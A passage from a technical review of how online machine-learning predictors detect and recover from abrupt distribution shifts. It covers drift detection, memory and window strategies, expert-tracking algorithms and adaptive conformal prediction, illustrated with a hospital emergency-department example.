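Suppose the model disagrees with 12% of the synthetic labels on the unlabelled patients. On the labelled patients, it disagrees with 11% of the synthetic labels and 16% of the true ones. The estimated error rate is 12 + (16 − 11), or 17%. The correction makes the estimate right on average however bad the synthetic labels are. If only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, the synthetic labels may stay the same, but the change will show up in the true labels.

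The rest of the method follows Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of limit on false alarms. Zhang and colleagues tested it with one true label and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In the first experiment, they gradually added noise to the images a classifier had to recognize. In the second, they gave a small language model harder questions from step 200 on. The steps in the table are approximate.

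| Task | True running error passes the limit | Alarm with true labels only | Alarm with added synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Question answering | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The synthetic labels cut the delay after the limit by about 20% in the first task and 12% in the second. A monitor without any true labels raised no alarm during the image experiment. Better synthetic labels shortened the delay more. On the questions, when the method adjusted how heavily it relied on the synthetic labels, the average alarm came at about step 509 with the weakest labelling model and step 450 with the strongest.

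These gains are useful but modest, and the tests were lenient about false alarms. The standard setting allowed a 25% probability of ever raising one. In the question-answering test of false alarms, the measured rate stayed below the 15% target throughout. Synthetic labels can also lengthen the delay, because combining the two sources widens the range of possible estimates, and the confidence bounds must allow for that. They shorten it only if they follow the true errors closely enough to make up for the wider range.

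The method also assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of current cases. The correction would be badly biased in fraud detection, where the first outcomes to arrive are mostly frauds. A hospital could meet the assumption by picking a few patients at random each day and recording their outcomes promptly.

### Stable and reactive states

False alarms matter mainly because of what the system does next. If it restarts after every alarm, it discards useful data whenever the alarm is false. *DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) instead treats an alarm as a reason to investigate. Its algorithm processes cases in batches and is always in one of two states.

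In the stable state, the algorithm uses and updates one main model. If that model's error on the newest batch exceeds its lowest past error by more than a set margin, the algorithm enters the reactive state. It then starts training a second model on new data only and keeps updating the old one. For each batch, it predicts with whichever model did better on the previous batch. After a fixed number of batches, it compares the two models over the whole reactive period, keeps the better one and returns to the stable state.

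After a false alarm, the old model usually does better in this comparison, so the system keeps it and all its data. Tahmasbi and colleagues prove that, in stable conditions, the chance of wrongly replacing the old model falls exponentially with how long it has been learning. After a real change, the system switches to the new model as soon as it is more accurate, so the trial period need not delay recovery much.

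A change during the reactive state could spoil the comparison, because both models would have learned from a mixture of old and new data. The algorithm therefore starts another model whenever it returns to the stable state. It also enters the reactive state if the main model does clearly worse than this newer one.

The researchers' bound on recovery time depends mainly on how reliably a real change triggers the reactive state. If each batch after a change has a 50% chance of triggering it, the reactive state lasts four batches, and the new model always beats the old one, the bound guarantees a 95% probability that the model in use will have learned only from new data within 19 batches. That model may still be inaccurate because it has been trained on few cases.

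Tahmasbi and colleagues compared DriftSurf with MDDM, a detector that restarts at every alarm, on 13 data streams, using the same simple kind of model for both. DriftSurf had a lower average error rate on seven streams, a higher one on three and the same on three. Its advantage was largest where false alarms were common. On one artificial stream with 20% added noise, its error rate was 24.6%, compared with 29.3% for MDDM. On a stream of forest-cover data, where MDDM signalled changes continually, the error rates were 26.8% for DriftSurf and 31.3% for MDDM.

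A trial period also makes a more sensitive detector practical. If the emergency department accepted a false alarm every 1,000 cases instead of every 10,000, CUSUM would detect a rise from 5% to 10% in about 334 labelled cases instead of 446. The department would then run a second model for a while about every five days, usually because of a false alarm.

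## How should the predictor relearn, and what should it do with old data?

Old data make predictions more accurate while the process stays the same and less accurate once it has changed. The predictor doesn't know when the last important shift happened, so any method of relearning has to guess how far back to look. There are four common approaches:

- A restart discards everything learned before a suspected change. Between restarts the predictor learns from every case, and it relies on a change detector to say when to start again.
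- A sliding window stores a fixed number of the latest cases. Each new case pushes out the oldest, and the predictor relearns from those that remain.
- Gradual discounting gives older cases less and less weight. For an average, this means storing a single number and replacing it after each case with (1 − β) × old average + β × newest case, where β is the weight of the newest case.
- Several learners with different memories can run side by side. The system stores all of them and predicts with whichever has done best lately, or with a weighted mixture.

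The table shows typical errors for each of these methods, applied to a running average of a noisy signal. The noise has a variance of 1, and the true mean jumps by 1 after 1,000 stable cases.

| Method | Before the jump | 10 new cases | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Restart exactly at the jump | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
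| Window of 100 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Discounting, β = 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Best of three windows (10, 100 and 1,000) | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The window and the discounted average recover quickly, but on a stable stream they stay about three times as noisy as the full average. Discounting improves faster at first because each new case immediately gets more weight than any old one, but it keeps traces of the old mean after the window has dropped it. The three windows together do nearly as well as the restart, but the last row assumes that the system always picks the best window, which a real system can't do.

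### Restarts and false alarms

When the predictor restarts after a shift, it stops using an out-of-date rule but has to learn a new one from very few cases, as it did at the start. If the alarm was false, the restart causes an unnecessary error spike. In the table's example, the typical error would be 0.03 before the restart and 0.32 ten cases after it, and would take 1,000 cases to fall back to 0.03.

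Suppose again that the emergency department's model needs 300 labelled cases to relearn. A system that restarts at every alarm would spend about 30% of its time relearning a rule it already had if there were one false alarm per 1,000 labelled cases, and about 3% if there were one per 10,000. DriftSurf avoids most of these needless restarts by trying out a new model before it discards the old one.

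Even after a real change, a restart can increase the error for a while if the jump is small. For a jump of size Δ and noise with standard deviation σ, the average of cases since the change becomes more accurate than the average of all cases after about (σ/Δ)² new cases, provided there are many more old cases than that. If the share of patients who need a bed rises from 30% to 40%, this takes about 24 new patients.

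### How long should the memory be?

Giannakopoulos and Palpanas, in *Revisiting the Effect of History on Learning Performance*, study how the best window size depends on the time between abrupt shifts. In one example, a spam filter learns from the last 30 days of a user's feedback. After 50 days, the user falls ill and wants the pharmacy emails that used to be spam. Ten days later, only a third of the filter's window reflects the new interests. The researchers measure how an algorithm's accuracy depends on the share of useful data in its window, then use this to estimate its average accuracy for each window size.

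If the mean jumps by Δ once every P cases, a running average over the last w cases has an average squared error of about σ²/w + Δ²w/(3P), which is smallest when w = (σ/Δ)√(3P). For a jump of one standard deviation (Δ = σ) every 10,000 cases, the best window is about 173 cases. The estimate is still off by about half the jump 86 cases later. A shorter window has a higher average error but shortens the run of bad predictions after each jump, so a department that caps its rolling error rate may prefer one.

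A predictor can use a different memory length for each thing it estimates. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (Madani, 2024) estimates how often each of many items occurs, such as the commands a computer user types. The method keeps a discounted average for each item, with its own β, and a short queue of recent counts. The queue reacts to changes faster but is noisier. When an item's frequency changes, its β can rise and later fall again. If β goes from 1 to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the discounted average equals the plain average since the change, so this works like a restart for that item alone. If only chest-pain patients have changed, a hospital could relearn their admission rate without disturbing its other estimates. Madani finds that the combined method does well on a range of artificial and real sequences, though it needs more storage and computation.

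### Fixed share

The exponentially weighted forecaster can choose among several learners or rules, but after a long stable period the one needed next may have almost no weight. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) solves this problem with fixed share. After each of the forecaster's usual updates, which use a learning rate η, fixed share replaces every weight v with (1 − α)v + α/N, where N is the number of rules and α is a small fraction, so no rule's weight falls below α/N. With α at 0.001, this redistributes a thousandth of the total weight equally among all the rules. *Putting Bayes to sleep* (Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth) describes such an update as "kind of like a weak restart".

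If a neglected rule's error rate after a shift is lower than the current favourite's by a gap g, the neglected rule catches up after at most about ln(N/α)/(ηg) cases on average. With 1,000 rules, α at 0.001 and a gap of 50 percentage points, that is about 370 cases if η is 0.074 and 37 if η is 0.74. Unlike in the ordinary forecaster, the length of the earlier stable period doesn't matter.

Sharing makes predictions less accurate on a stable stream, because some weight always stays with bad rules. The guarantee allows for about α/η extra errors per case, or 1.4 percentage points at the lower learning rate and 0.14 at the higher one. But a higher learning rate makes the forecaster overreact to individual cases.

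*Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2012) proves an upper bound on fixed share's regret against a comparator that may switch rules. For 10,000 cases, 1,000 rules and four switches, the bound is about 620 excess errors, compared with 186 for the ordinary forecaster against a single rule. Guaranteeing this bound requires setting α and η for the right number of cases and switches. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes AdaNormalHedge, an alternative with no parameters to set.

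### Regret on every interval

A limit on total regret would still allow most of those 620 errors to come in one run. Adaptive regret addresses this by comparing the learner's loss on every interval of consecutive cases with that of the best single rule for that interval, and taking the largest difference. Hazan and Seshadhri introduced the measure in *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments* because they considered ordinary regret "too encumbered with the past to be able to shift rapidly".

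Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share, with suitable settings, has an adaptive regret of at most √((L/2) ln(eNL)) over all intervals of up to L cases, where N is the number of rules. The table gives this limit for N = 1,000.

| Longest interval, L | Excess errors allowed | Share of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 500 | 59 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% |
| 10,000 | 293 | 2.9% |

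With the settings for 500 cases, the forecaster's expected excess errors are at most about 59 in any interval of up to 500 cases, however long the stream. It could therefore be wrong for at most about 59 cases in a row while some rule was right on all of them. The ordinary guarantee for a million cases allowed a run of 1,860.

This is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for the emergency department, which wanted at most 10% errors over any 500 consecutive patients. Even if some rule errs on only 5% of each such group, the guarantee allows an error rate of 17%. When a group spans a change point, the best single rule may err on much more than 5% of it.

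The settings also depend on the length of interval that matters. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) removes the need to choose a length. Its method runs copies of a standard low-regret algorithm, each started at a different time, and combines their predictions. The combined predictor is close to optimal on every interval.

### Choosing how much history a deep network uses

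*Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to neural networks. Its method, AWE, treats the network and its training procedure as a black box, so it works with any online classifier. Data arrive in rounds, each with many cases.

AWE maintains copies of the network on overlapping time intervals of many lengths. Each copy starts afresh, trains only on data from its interval and is dropped when the interval ends. The number of active copies grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so doubling the length of the stream adds a few. Baby and colleagues prove that, at any time after a shift, at least one active copy has trained only on data from the new distribution, and on at least a quarter of the data that has arrived since the shift.

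To find that copy, the system reserves some labelled cases from each round to measure every copy's accuracy. It estimates accuracy from the latest round, then from the latest two, four, eight and so on, and stops when doubling the history changes the estimate by more than chance would explain. It then predicts with either the best copy or a mixture weighted by accuracy, whichever did better on the reserved cases.

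Baby and colleagues tested AWE with five training methods on three datasets of satellite images, news headlines and research papers, whose content changes naturally over the years. AWE raised average accuracy in all 15 combinations, by between 0.1 and 3.2 percentage points. Daniely and colleagues' method lowered it in 12 of the 15, by up to 6.2 points. Baby and colleagues attribute this to the method's choice of intervals, which may leave no copy with enough data from the newest distribution.

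These gains are consistent but small, and they don't remove the first spike after a jump. AWE chooses among its copies by their accuracy in earlier rounds, which may be a poor guide to the first round after an abrupt shift. The researchers think this may explain the occasional drops they saw, which were soon followed by improvement.

### Which examples are worth keeping?

A system with limited storage must choose which cases to keep. *OCRR* (Grassi, 2026) presents a benchmark of how well classifiers learn from user corrections. One of its two datasets, Banking77, contains bank customers' questions in 77 categories. Each system first learns 67 of them, then receives questions from the other ten and is told the right answer after each mistake. The benchmark measures accuracy on both new and old categories.

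Grassi's own system stores labelled questions as lists of numbers produced by a fixed language model. It classifies a new question by a vote among the five most similar stored ones, so a correction can be used as soon as it is stored. The table shows the results of different rules for which examples to keep. A random reservoir replaces stored examples at random so that every example seen so far has an equal chance of being in the store.

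| Examples kept | Accuracy on new categories | Accuracy on old categories | Corrections to reach 70% on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88.7% | 95.4% | 100 |
| Random 5,000 | 88.3% | 94.3% | 135 |
| Random 1,000 | 80.7% | 89.7% | 351 |
| Random 100 | 48.3% | 50.9% | Never |
| Latest 5,000 | 92.2% | 55.2% | 63 |
| Latest 500 | 97.8% | 6.1% | 18 |
| Latest 100 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 12 |

The smallest window learned the new categories fastest and forgot nearly everything else. The reservoir of 5,000 was slower but did almost as well as keeping every example.

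Systems that adjusted a network's weights after each correction usually learned slowly or forgot what they had learned. One such system, a simple classifier, reached 54.4% accuracy on new categories and 92.8% on old ones. A large language model fitted with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, reached 77.1% on new categories, but its accuracy on old ones fell from 67.5% to 10.8%. Grassi acknowledges that replaying old examples might have reduced this forgetting.

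The results call for some caution because the benchmark's only author also designed its leading system, and each result comes from just three runs. The abstract emphasizes a 32.6-point lead on new categories over a rival with the same amount of storage. Another rival, kNN-LM, which also stores examples without a limit, came much closer to Grassi's unlimited version, scoring 82.3% on new categories and 96.3% on old ones. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from storing examples.

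The benchmark also tests only one kind of shift, in which new categories appear but the correct answers to old questions never change. Old examples can therefore only help. If a hospital policy reversed the right answer for some patients, a reservoir full of old cases would keep biasing predictions toward the wrong answer. The stream contains only new categories, which makes a short window look worse than it would at a real bank, where most customers would keep asking familiar questions.

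### When old conditions return

Discarding old data does the most harm when the conditions that produced them return. Suppose an emergency department has a winter model and a summer model, each of which errs on 10% of patients in its own season and 60% in the other. If the system discards the old model whenever the season changes, it needs 300 labelled cases to relearn. If it stores both and chooses between them with fixed share (η = 0.74, α = 0.001), the right model's weight catches up with the other's within about 21 cases.

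With thousands of candidate rules, the system also benefits from keeping track of which ones have been useful. Fixed share gives the same small amount of weight to every rule, including those that have never worked. Bousquet and Warmuth (2002) instead distribute the shared weight according to the rules' past weights in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*. In their simplest version, a rule that held nearly all the weight for half of the stream gets about α/2 per case instead of α/N. With 1,000 rules and the same settings as before, its recovery would take at most about 21 cases instead of 37. This version stores one extra number per rule, the average of its past weights. A version that favours recent weights has a better guarantee but needs more storage.

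Memory doesn't always improve the guarantee. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (Robinson and Herbster, 2021) considers 500,000 rules and a comparator that switches 40 times in 4,000 cases. When the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, fixed share's regret is at most about 760. The bound for Koolen and colleagues' algorithm is about 550 if the comparator uses only four different rules, but about 780 if it uses 20. Under mild conditions, Robinson and Herbster's own algorithm has a better bound than fixed share whenever the number of different rules doesn't exceed the number of switches.

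These algorithms treat the rules as fixed, but the winter and summer models would keep learning. In *Freezing and Sleeping*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) ask whether each learner should use all the data or only the data from its own periods. The two seasonal models should probably use separate data. If the winter model also trained on every summer patient, it would have to relearn each autumn, and a neural network would also have a stability gap.

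### Measured recovery after abrupt shifts

*Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a network recovers with a method called AURA. Before deployment, AURA trains on many streams of changing data to find a short list of numbers (500 in the test of abrupt shifts) from which it can reconstruct the network's adjustable weights. Once the network is in use, a Kalman filter predicts how these numbers will change, then uses each labelled case to correct the prediction. It makes larger corrections when its estimates are more uncertain.

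The researchers applied five abrupt corruptions, such as fog and pixelation, to photographs. The network received 15 labelled images per update. The table shows the network's average error rate with a simple version of AURA and with a more flexible one.

| Updates after the shift | Labelled images | Simple version | Flexible version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 150 | 27.7% | 23.3% |
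| 20 | 300 | 21.7% | 19.1% |
| 40 | 600 | 19.4% | 17.7% |

Both versions reduced the error rate by about 58% in 40 updates, with most of the improvement in the first ten. If the emergency department labelled every patient, 600 cases would take about three days. AURA's recovery from abrupt changes is encouraging because it had trained only on gradual ones.

This test included no other method, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training would have recovered more slowly. In a separate test with gradual corruption and the same number of labels, the simple version had an average error rate of 14.3%, compared with 22.4% for ordinary training. Gerson and colleagues list abrupt shifts among AURA's weaknesses, because its predictions about how the weights will change may be temporarily misleading. They suggest adding a change detector, increasing the filter's uncertainty after a shift, or resetting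 it.

Mandapati (2025), in *Meta-Continual Mobility Forecasting for Proactive Handover Prediction*, measured recovery in a model that predicts where a phone user will move next, so the network can switch the phone between base stations in time. Before deployment, the model is trained to find starting weights that can adapt from few examples. When its recent errors become unusually large, it updates on the latest ten cases, with a penalty for moving too far from those starting weights, which is similar to restarting from a good starting point.

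After a sudden turn, the model's average error rose from 4.3 to 6.2 metres, then fell to 4.6 metres within ten steps. Mandapati reports that the model recovered in 11 steps, compared with 28 for a model that never updates. After a sudden change of speed, it recovered in 9 steps, compared with 22 for the model that never updates.

The comparison with a fixed model is hard to interpret, since that model's error after a turn also fell, from 7.9 to 5.5 metres in 20 steps, without any learning. The error probably fell because the model's inputs are the user's recent positions, which after a while all come from the new direction. Some of the adaptive model's recovery probably has the same cause. The recovery times are also uncertain. Mandapati defines recovery as a return to within 80% of the earlier accuracy, but on the most natural readings of that definition, the errors reported after a turn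 imply shorter times than the reported ones for both models.

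## Can stated uncertainty stay correct while the predictor relearns?

While a predictor relearns, its answers can still be useful if they come with an accurate margin of error. Conformal prediction calculates this margin from the model's past errors rather than from the model's own confidence, which often stays high when accuracy falls. Suppose the emergency department predicts how many hours each patient will stay, and wants an interval that contains the actual length of stay for 90% of patients. It sorts the errors for the last 99 patients by size and takes the 90th smallest, say 3 hours. The interval for the next patient is then the prediction plus or minus 3 hours.

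This works with any model if old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. The next patient's error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, with n past errors and a target miss rate α, the margin is the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up (Lai and Raskutti, 2026, *Online Localized Conformal Prediction*).

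With a 10% target, this rule needs at least nine past errors. At the start of a task the department has fewer, so only an infinite interval would guarantee 90% coverage. Soon afterwards the interval is finite but unreliable, because the 90% is an average over all the sets of past errors the department could have collected. For independent cases from a fixed source, *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) quotes a bound on the average gap between 90% and the coverage from one particular set of errors. The bound is 6 percentage points at the 100th case and 1.7 at the 1,000th.

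### Why coverage fails at a change point

After an abrupt shift, the stored errors come from a process that no longer exists. Suppose the errors for 9,000 past patients were all below 3 hours, and a reorganization then pushes every new error above 5 hours. The margin stays below 3 hours until new errors make up more than a tenth of those stored, so the next 1,000 intervals all miss. If the department keeps only the latest 1,000 errors, the first 100 intervals miss. Milder shifts also make intervals miss more often. If errors follow a bell curve and their average moves by two standard deviations, a 90% interval contains only 36% of outcomes. If their spread doubles instead, the interval contains 59%.

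One event can affect different predictors very unevenly. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight supply-chain tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic, such as predicting an order's payment terms. The models, each a long series of small decision trees, were trained on data from before February 2020. Lee calibrated them on data from February to July 2020, then tested them on later data without recalibrating. Their conformal predictors output sets of possible answers, which were meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The table shows the average fall in this coverage over 50 training runs, and the share of each model's total reliance on its inputs that fell on the most important one.

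| Prediction task | Reliance on top input | Fall in coverage, points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 54.2% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 50.7% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 48.8% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 47.3% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 42.6% | 0.1 |
| Delivery terms, per item | 28.9% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 23.9% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 23.7% | 8.5 |

The three worst failures all occurred in models that relied heavily on one input. When such an input becomes misleading, the model can be confidently wrong and leave the right answer out of its prediction set. The sales-office model did not fail this way, which Lee attributes to a second important input whose values stayed fairly stable. Standard tests flagged a change in the data on all eight tasks, so they did not help identify which models would fail.

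The pandemic may not be the main cause of the worst failures. Lee found that the models that failed badly used transaction identifiers, and only about 2% of the identifier values appeared in both the training and test periods. New transactions bring new identifiers in any year. The link between reliance on one input and loss of coverage also held across 16 tasks from nine fields, but it was much weaker for random forests and neural networks. A hospital could still measure this reliance as a warning, since doing so requires no data from after the shift.

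### Adaptive Conformal Inference

Adaptive Conformal Inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the margin after every outcome. It chooses the margin with a working level, which starts at the target miss rate α and then moves:

new level = old level + γ × (α − miss).

Here miss is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. A lower level gives a wider interval. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss. Moving from 0.10 to 0.01, where the interval is wide enough to cover 99% of the stored errors, takes 20 misses, or more if some intervals hit along the way.

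If the level falls below 0, the interval becomes infinite and the next outcome is certain to be a hit. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next outcome is certain to be a miss. The level therefore can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, whatever the data do. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, show how this leads to ACI's long-run guarantee. After T cases, the share of misses differs from α by at most

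max(first level, 1 − first level)/(γT) + 1/T.

With the settings above, this is 181/T, or about 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.4 after 50,000. At 208 visits a day, 1,000 cases take five days and 50,000 take eight months. After five days, the guarantee still allows a miss rate of 28%.

The guarantee is looser than it needs to be because most of its allowance is for too few misses. Under the update rule, the number of misses beyond the expected 10% over any stretch of cases equals the fall in the level divided by γ. The level starts at 0.10 and can fall only to just below 0, so the total since the start can never be more than 21 misses above target. A later stretch may have many more excess misses, because the level may be much higher at its start.

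### Bursts of misses and uninformative intervals

Suppose the first 1,000 intervals all contain the outcome. The level rises from 0.10 to 0.60, which makes the interval wide enough for only 40% of the stored errors. If the data then change abruptly, the next 134 intervals can all miss before the level drops below 0. Only 11.8% of the 1,134 intervals have missed, which is close to the target, but every interval in the past 15 hours has been wrong. Starting from the highest level the rule allows, 223 intervals in a row could miss. The rule therefore strictly limits consecutive misses, which a low-regret guarantee doesn't do, but only because the interval eventually becomes infinite.

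Coverage can also be correct when the intervals are useless and staff would learn more from an open refusal to predict. If outcomes become so erratic that every finite interval misses, ACI settles into a cycle of one miss and nine infinite intervals, with coverage of exactly 90%. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, prove that a method can have perfect long-run coverage even if every interval is empty or infinite.

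Sanchela and Anand (2026), in *Local Matters*, argue that forecasters should instead measure coverage over the short periods in which people make decisions. In their example, a neural network without ACI produced 90% intervals for wind power that contained 90.2% of outcomes over 1,000 steps, but only 54.7% in a selection of 24-hour windows. They show that ACI only partly meets a local coverage requirement after sudden shifts, and propose a variant that makes larger corrections when recent coverage has been poor. They report that this variant improved local coverage on nine energy datasets.

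No method can deliver 90% coverage in every short window, because some misses cluster by chance. If each interval has an independent 10% chance of missing, about one 24-case window in 12 contains five or more misses, so its coverage is below 80%. A requirement on short-window coverage needs to allow for this, for example by limiting how often coverage over 24 cases may fall below 70%.

### The cost of strict long-run coverage

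A larger step size makes ACI react faster. At 0.05, two misses in a row lower the level from 0.10 to 0.01, and the permitted deviation after 1,000 cases shrinks from 18 points to 1.9. But three misses in a row produce an infinite interval, even if they happened by chance. On stable simulated data, El Halabi and Brandt found that raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.128 worsened a combined measure of interval width and misses by about 7% without improving coverage.

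DtACI and AgACI run copies of ACI with different step sizes and combine them, so the user doesn't have to choose a single step size. This doesn't necessarily help much after an abrupt shift. In a simulation by Lai and Raskutti with one change point, DtACI had 89.8% coverage and an average interval width of 7.84, compared with 90.0% and 7.91 for ACI.

Gui and colleagues prove that some of the error ACI introduces into interval widths is unavoidable. An ideal predictor that knows the true process would give every interval exactly a 10% chance of missing. By luck alone, its number of misses after T cases would typically differ from the expected number by about 0.3√T, or 30 after 10,000 cases and 300 after a million. With a step size of 0.005, ACI keeps that difference to at most 181 for a stream of any length. To do this, it has to keep making intervals wider or narrower than they should be.

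Gui and colleagues describe how strict a guarantee is with an exponent β, where the share of misses over T cases must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. ACI with a fixed step size has β = 1. Gui and colleagues say a method disagrees with the ideal predictor on a case when only one of the two intervals contains the outcome. Learning the right margin from data already produces on the order of √T disagreements, and requiring any β up to 1/2 does not raise that order of growth. Above 1/2, the disagreements must grow at least as fast as T^β, so at β = 1 they affect at least a fixed share of cases for as long as the system runs.

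The alternative uses ordinary conformal prediction and intervenes only when the next outcome could push the number of misses past a set limit. It then gives an infinite interval to force a hit, or an empty one to force a miss. With β = 0.3 and a constant of 0.5, the limit after 10,000 cases is about 315 misses above or below target, ten times the usual chance variation. In simulations of 250,000 stable cases, interventions at this setting had almost no downside.

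Because of the same leniency, the method protects poorly against an abrupt shift, and hundreds of intervals in a row could miss before the first intervention. A department might accept that if its data rarely change, but probably should not if it expects a shift. Gui and colleagues leave open how to combine their guarantee with adaptation to changing data.

### Choosing better errors to calibrate on

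ACI changes how the system uses its stored errors but not the errors themselves, which go out of date as the model relearns. The large errors the model makes just after a shift remain stored and keep the intervals wide long after the model has recovered.

*Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) recomputes every stored error with the latest model after each outcome. A model's error on a case it has learned from is usually smaller than its error on a new case, so each recomputed error has to come from a version of the model trained without that case. For kernel ridge regression and similar models, dividing the ordinary error by 1 − s gives this result without retraining, where s measures how strongly the case's own outcome influences its prediction. If the ordinary error is 2 hours and s is 0.2, the recomputed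 error is 2.5 hours.

Jun and Ohn tested the method on simulated streams of 1,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed abruptly after case 250. The table compares ACI with stored and recomputed errors, using the same type of model and a 90% target.

| Simulation | Errors | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear relation | Stored | 95.5% | 4.13 |
| Linear relation | Recomputed | 90.5% | 2.89 |
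| Curved relation | Stored | 93.7% | 2.63 |
| Curved relation | Recomputed | 90.3% | 2.13 |

Recomputing made the intervals 30% narrower in the first simulation and 19% narrower in the second, and brought coverage closer to the target. The method also does better in the plots of local coverage, but these average over 250 cases, so 25 consecutive misses would lower the curve by only ten percentage points. The main limitation is that no such exact shortcut exists for most neural networks.

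A single margin for every case is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Lai and Raskutti's method, OLCP, addresses this by giving more weight to past errors on cases whose inputs resemble the new one. It also adjusts the working level as ACI does, but keeps it between 0 and 1, so its intervals are always finite. As a result, it lacks ACI's unconditional guarantee, because it can't widen the interval any further if its widest one still misses.

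Their simulation with a change point shows why similarity can matter after a shift. Each value was about 0.8 times the previous one, plus noise, until the factor abruptly became −0.8. A predictor that still multiplies by 0.8 is then off by about 1.6 times the previous value, so its errors are large only when that value is far from zero. OLCP restored coverage to 90.1% with substantially narrower intervals than ACI. On three real datasets, a version that combines several definitions of "similar" had intervals 5% to 17% narrower than ACI's at almost the same coverage. Right after a change, though, most of the similar stored cases still come from the old process.

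Liang and colleagues use a change detector to decide which errors to keep. Their method, DriftOCP, works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 cases and so on, and takes the margin for each round from the errors in the previous one. After every outcome, it checks every block of cases that starts in the current round and ends with the latest case. If the share of hits in any block is too far from 90%, it goes back to a round of three cases.

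DriftOCP is judged by the gap between 90% and each interval's true chance of containing the outcome, given the past data. A method that gives nine infinite intervals for every empty one covers 90% of outcomes in the long run, but its average gap is 18 points. If the cases are independent, the distribution changes N times, and the model is trained on separate data, DriftOCP's total gap over T cases is at most of the order of √((N + 1)T), ignoring logarithmic factors. No method that sets its margin from past errors can improve on that order. With four changes in 10,000 cases, the formula gives an average gap of 2.2 points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

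Those constants are so large that, with the alarm threshold from the proof and a 10% target miss rate, the method cannot raise an alarm in the first 9,840 cases, even if every interval misses. Until then, it adapts only when a new round begins. A deployed version would need a much lower threshold, which the proof does not cover.

### When outcomes arrive late

ACI adjusts its intervals according to whether earlier ones missed, so it has to wait for their outcomes. El Halabi and Brandt study a version for outcomes that arrive a fixed number of cases late. It calculates the level for each new case from the level used for the case whose outcome has just arrived and whether that case's interval missed. This amounts to running several copies of ACI in rotation, as with the weighted forecaster when outcomes are late. With a delay of five cases, there are five copies, and each learns from a fifth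 of the cases.

Each copy has to accumulate its own misses before it adjusts, so delay multiplies the reaction time. The table shows how many cases after a shift it takes for the level to fall from 0.10 to 0.01 if every interval misses. A delay of one means each outcome arrives before the next prediction.

| Step size | Delay of 1 | Delay of 10 | Delay of 40 | Delay of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
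| 0.005 | 20 | 200 | 800 | 4,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 20 | 80 | 400 |

In the emergency department, a delay of 40 cases lasts less than five hours, but at the smallest step size the level would take almost four days to adjust. Delay also multiplies the deviation that the long-run guarantee permits. With a delay of 40 cases and a step size of 0.005, that deviation is still 14.5 percentage points after 50,000 cases. In practice, the intervals also widen because new errors enter the collection, so recovery can be faster than these figures imply.

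El Halabi and Brandt measured recovery in simulations where the distribution of errors changed abruptly. They defined a dip as starting when coverage over the latest 100 cases fell below 89% and ending when it first returned to that level. The table shows the average number of cases the first dip lasted when the system calibrated on the latest 250 errors.

| Change in the errors | Delay of 1 | Delay of 5 | Delay of 20 | Delay of 40 |
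|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average moves by 1 standard deviation | 99 | 151 | 192 | 178 |
| Average moves by 2 | 101 | 158 | 150 | 143 |
| Average moves by 4 | 102 | 131 | 119 | 114 |
| Spread doubles | 136 | 162 | 195 | 223 |
| Spread grows eightfold | 132 | 165 | 155 | 143 |

Dips were shortest without delay in all five rows, but beyond a delay of five they often became shorter again. One reason is that the researchers chose the best step size separately for each setting, and chose larger ones at the longest delays. The results therefore don't show how delay alone would affect the length of a dip at a fixed step size.

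The measure also understates the harm. A dozen misses in quick succession can keep the 100-case rate below 89% until they leave the window, so a dip lasting about 100 cases may reflect a brief burst of misses or a much longer failure. Coverage generally fell further when the delay was longer. For example, after a move of four standard deviations with a delay of 40, nearly all of the first 40 intervals would miss, lowering the 100-case rate from 90% to about 54%.

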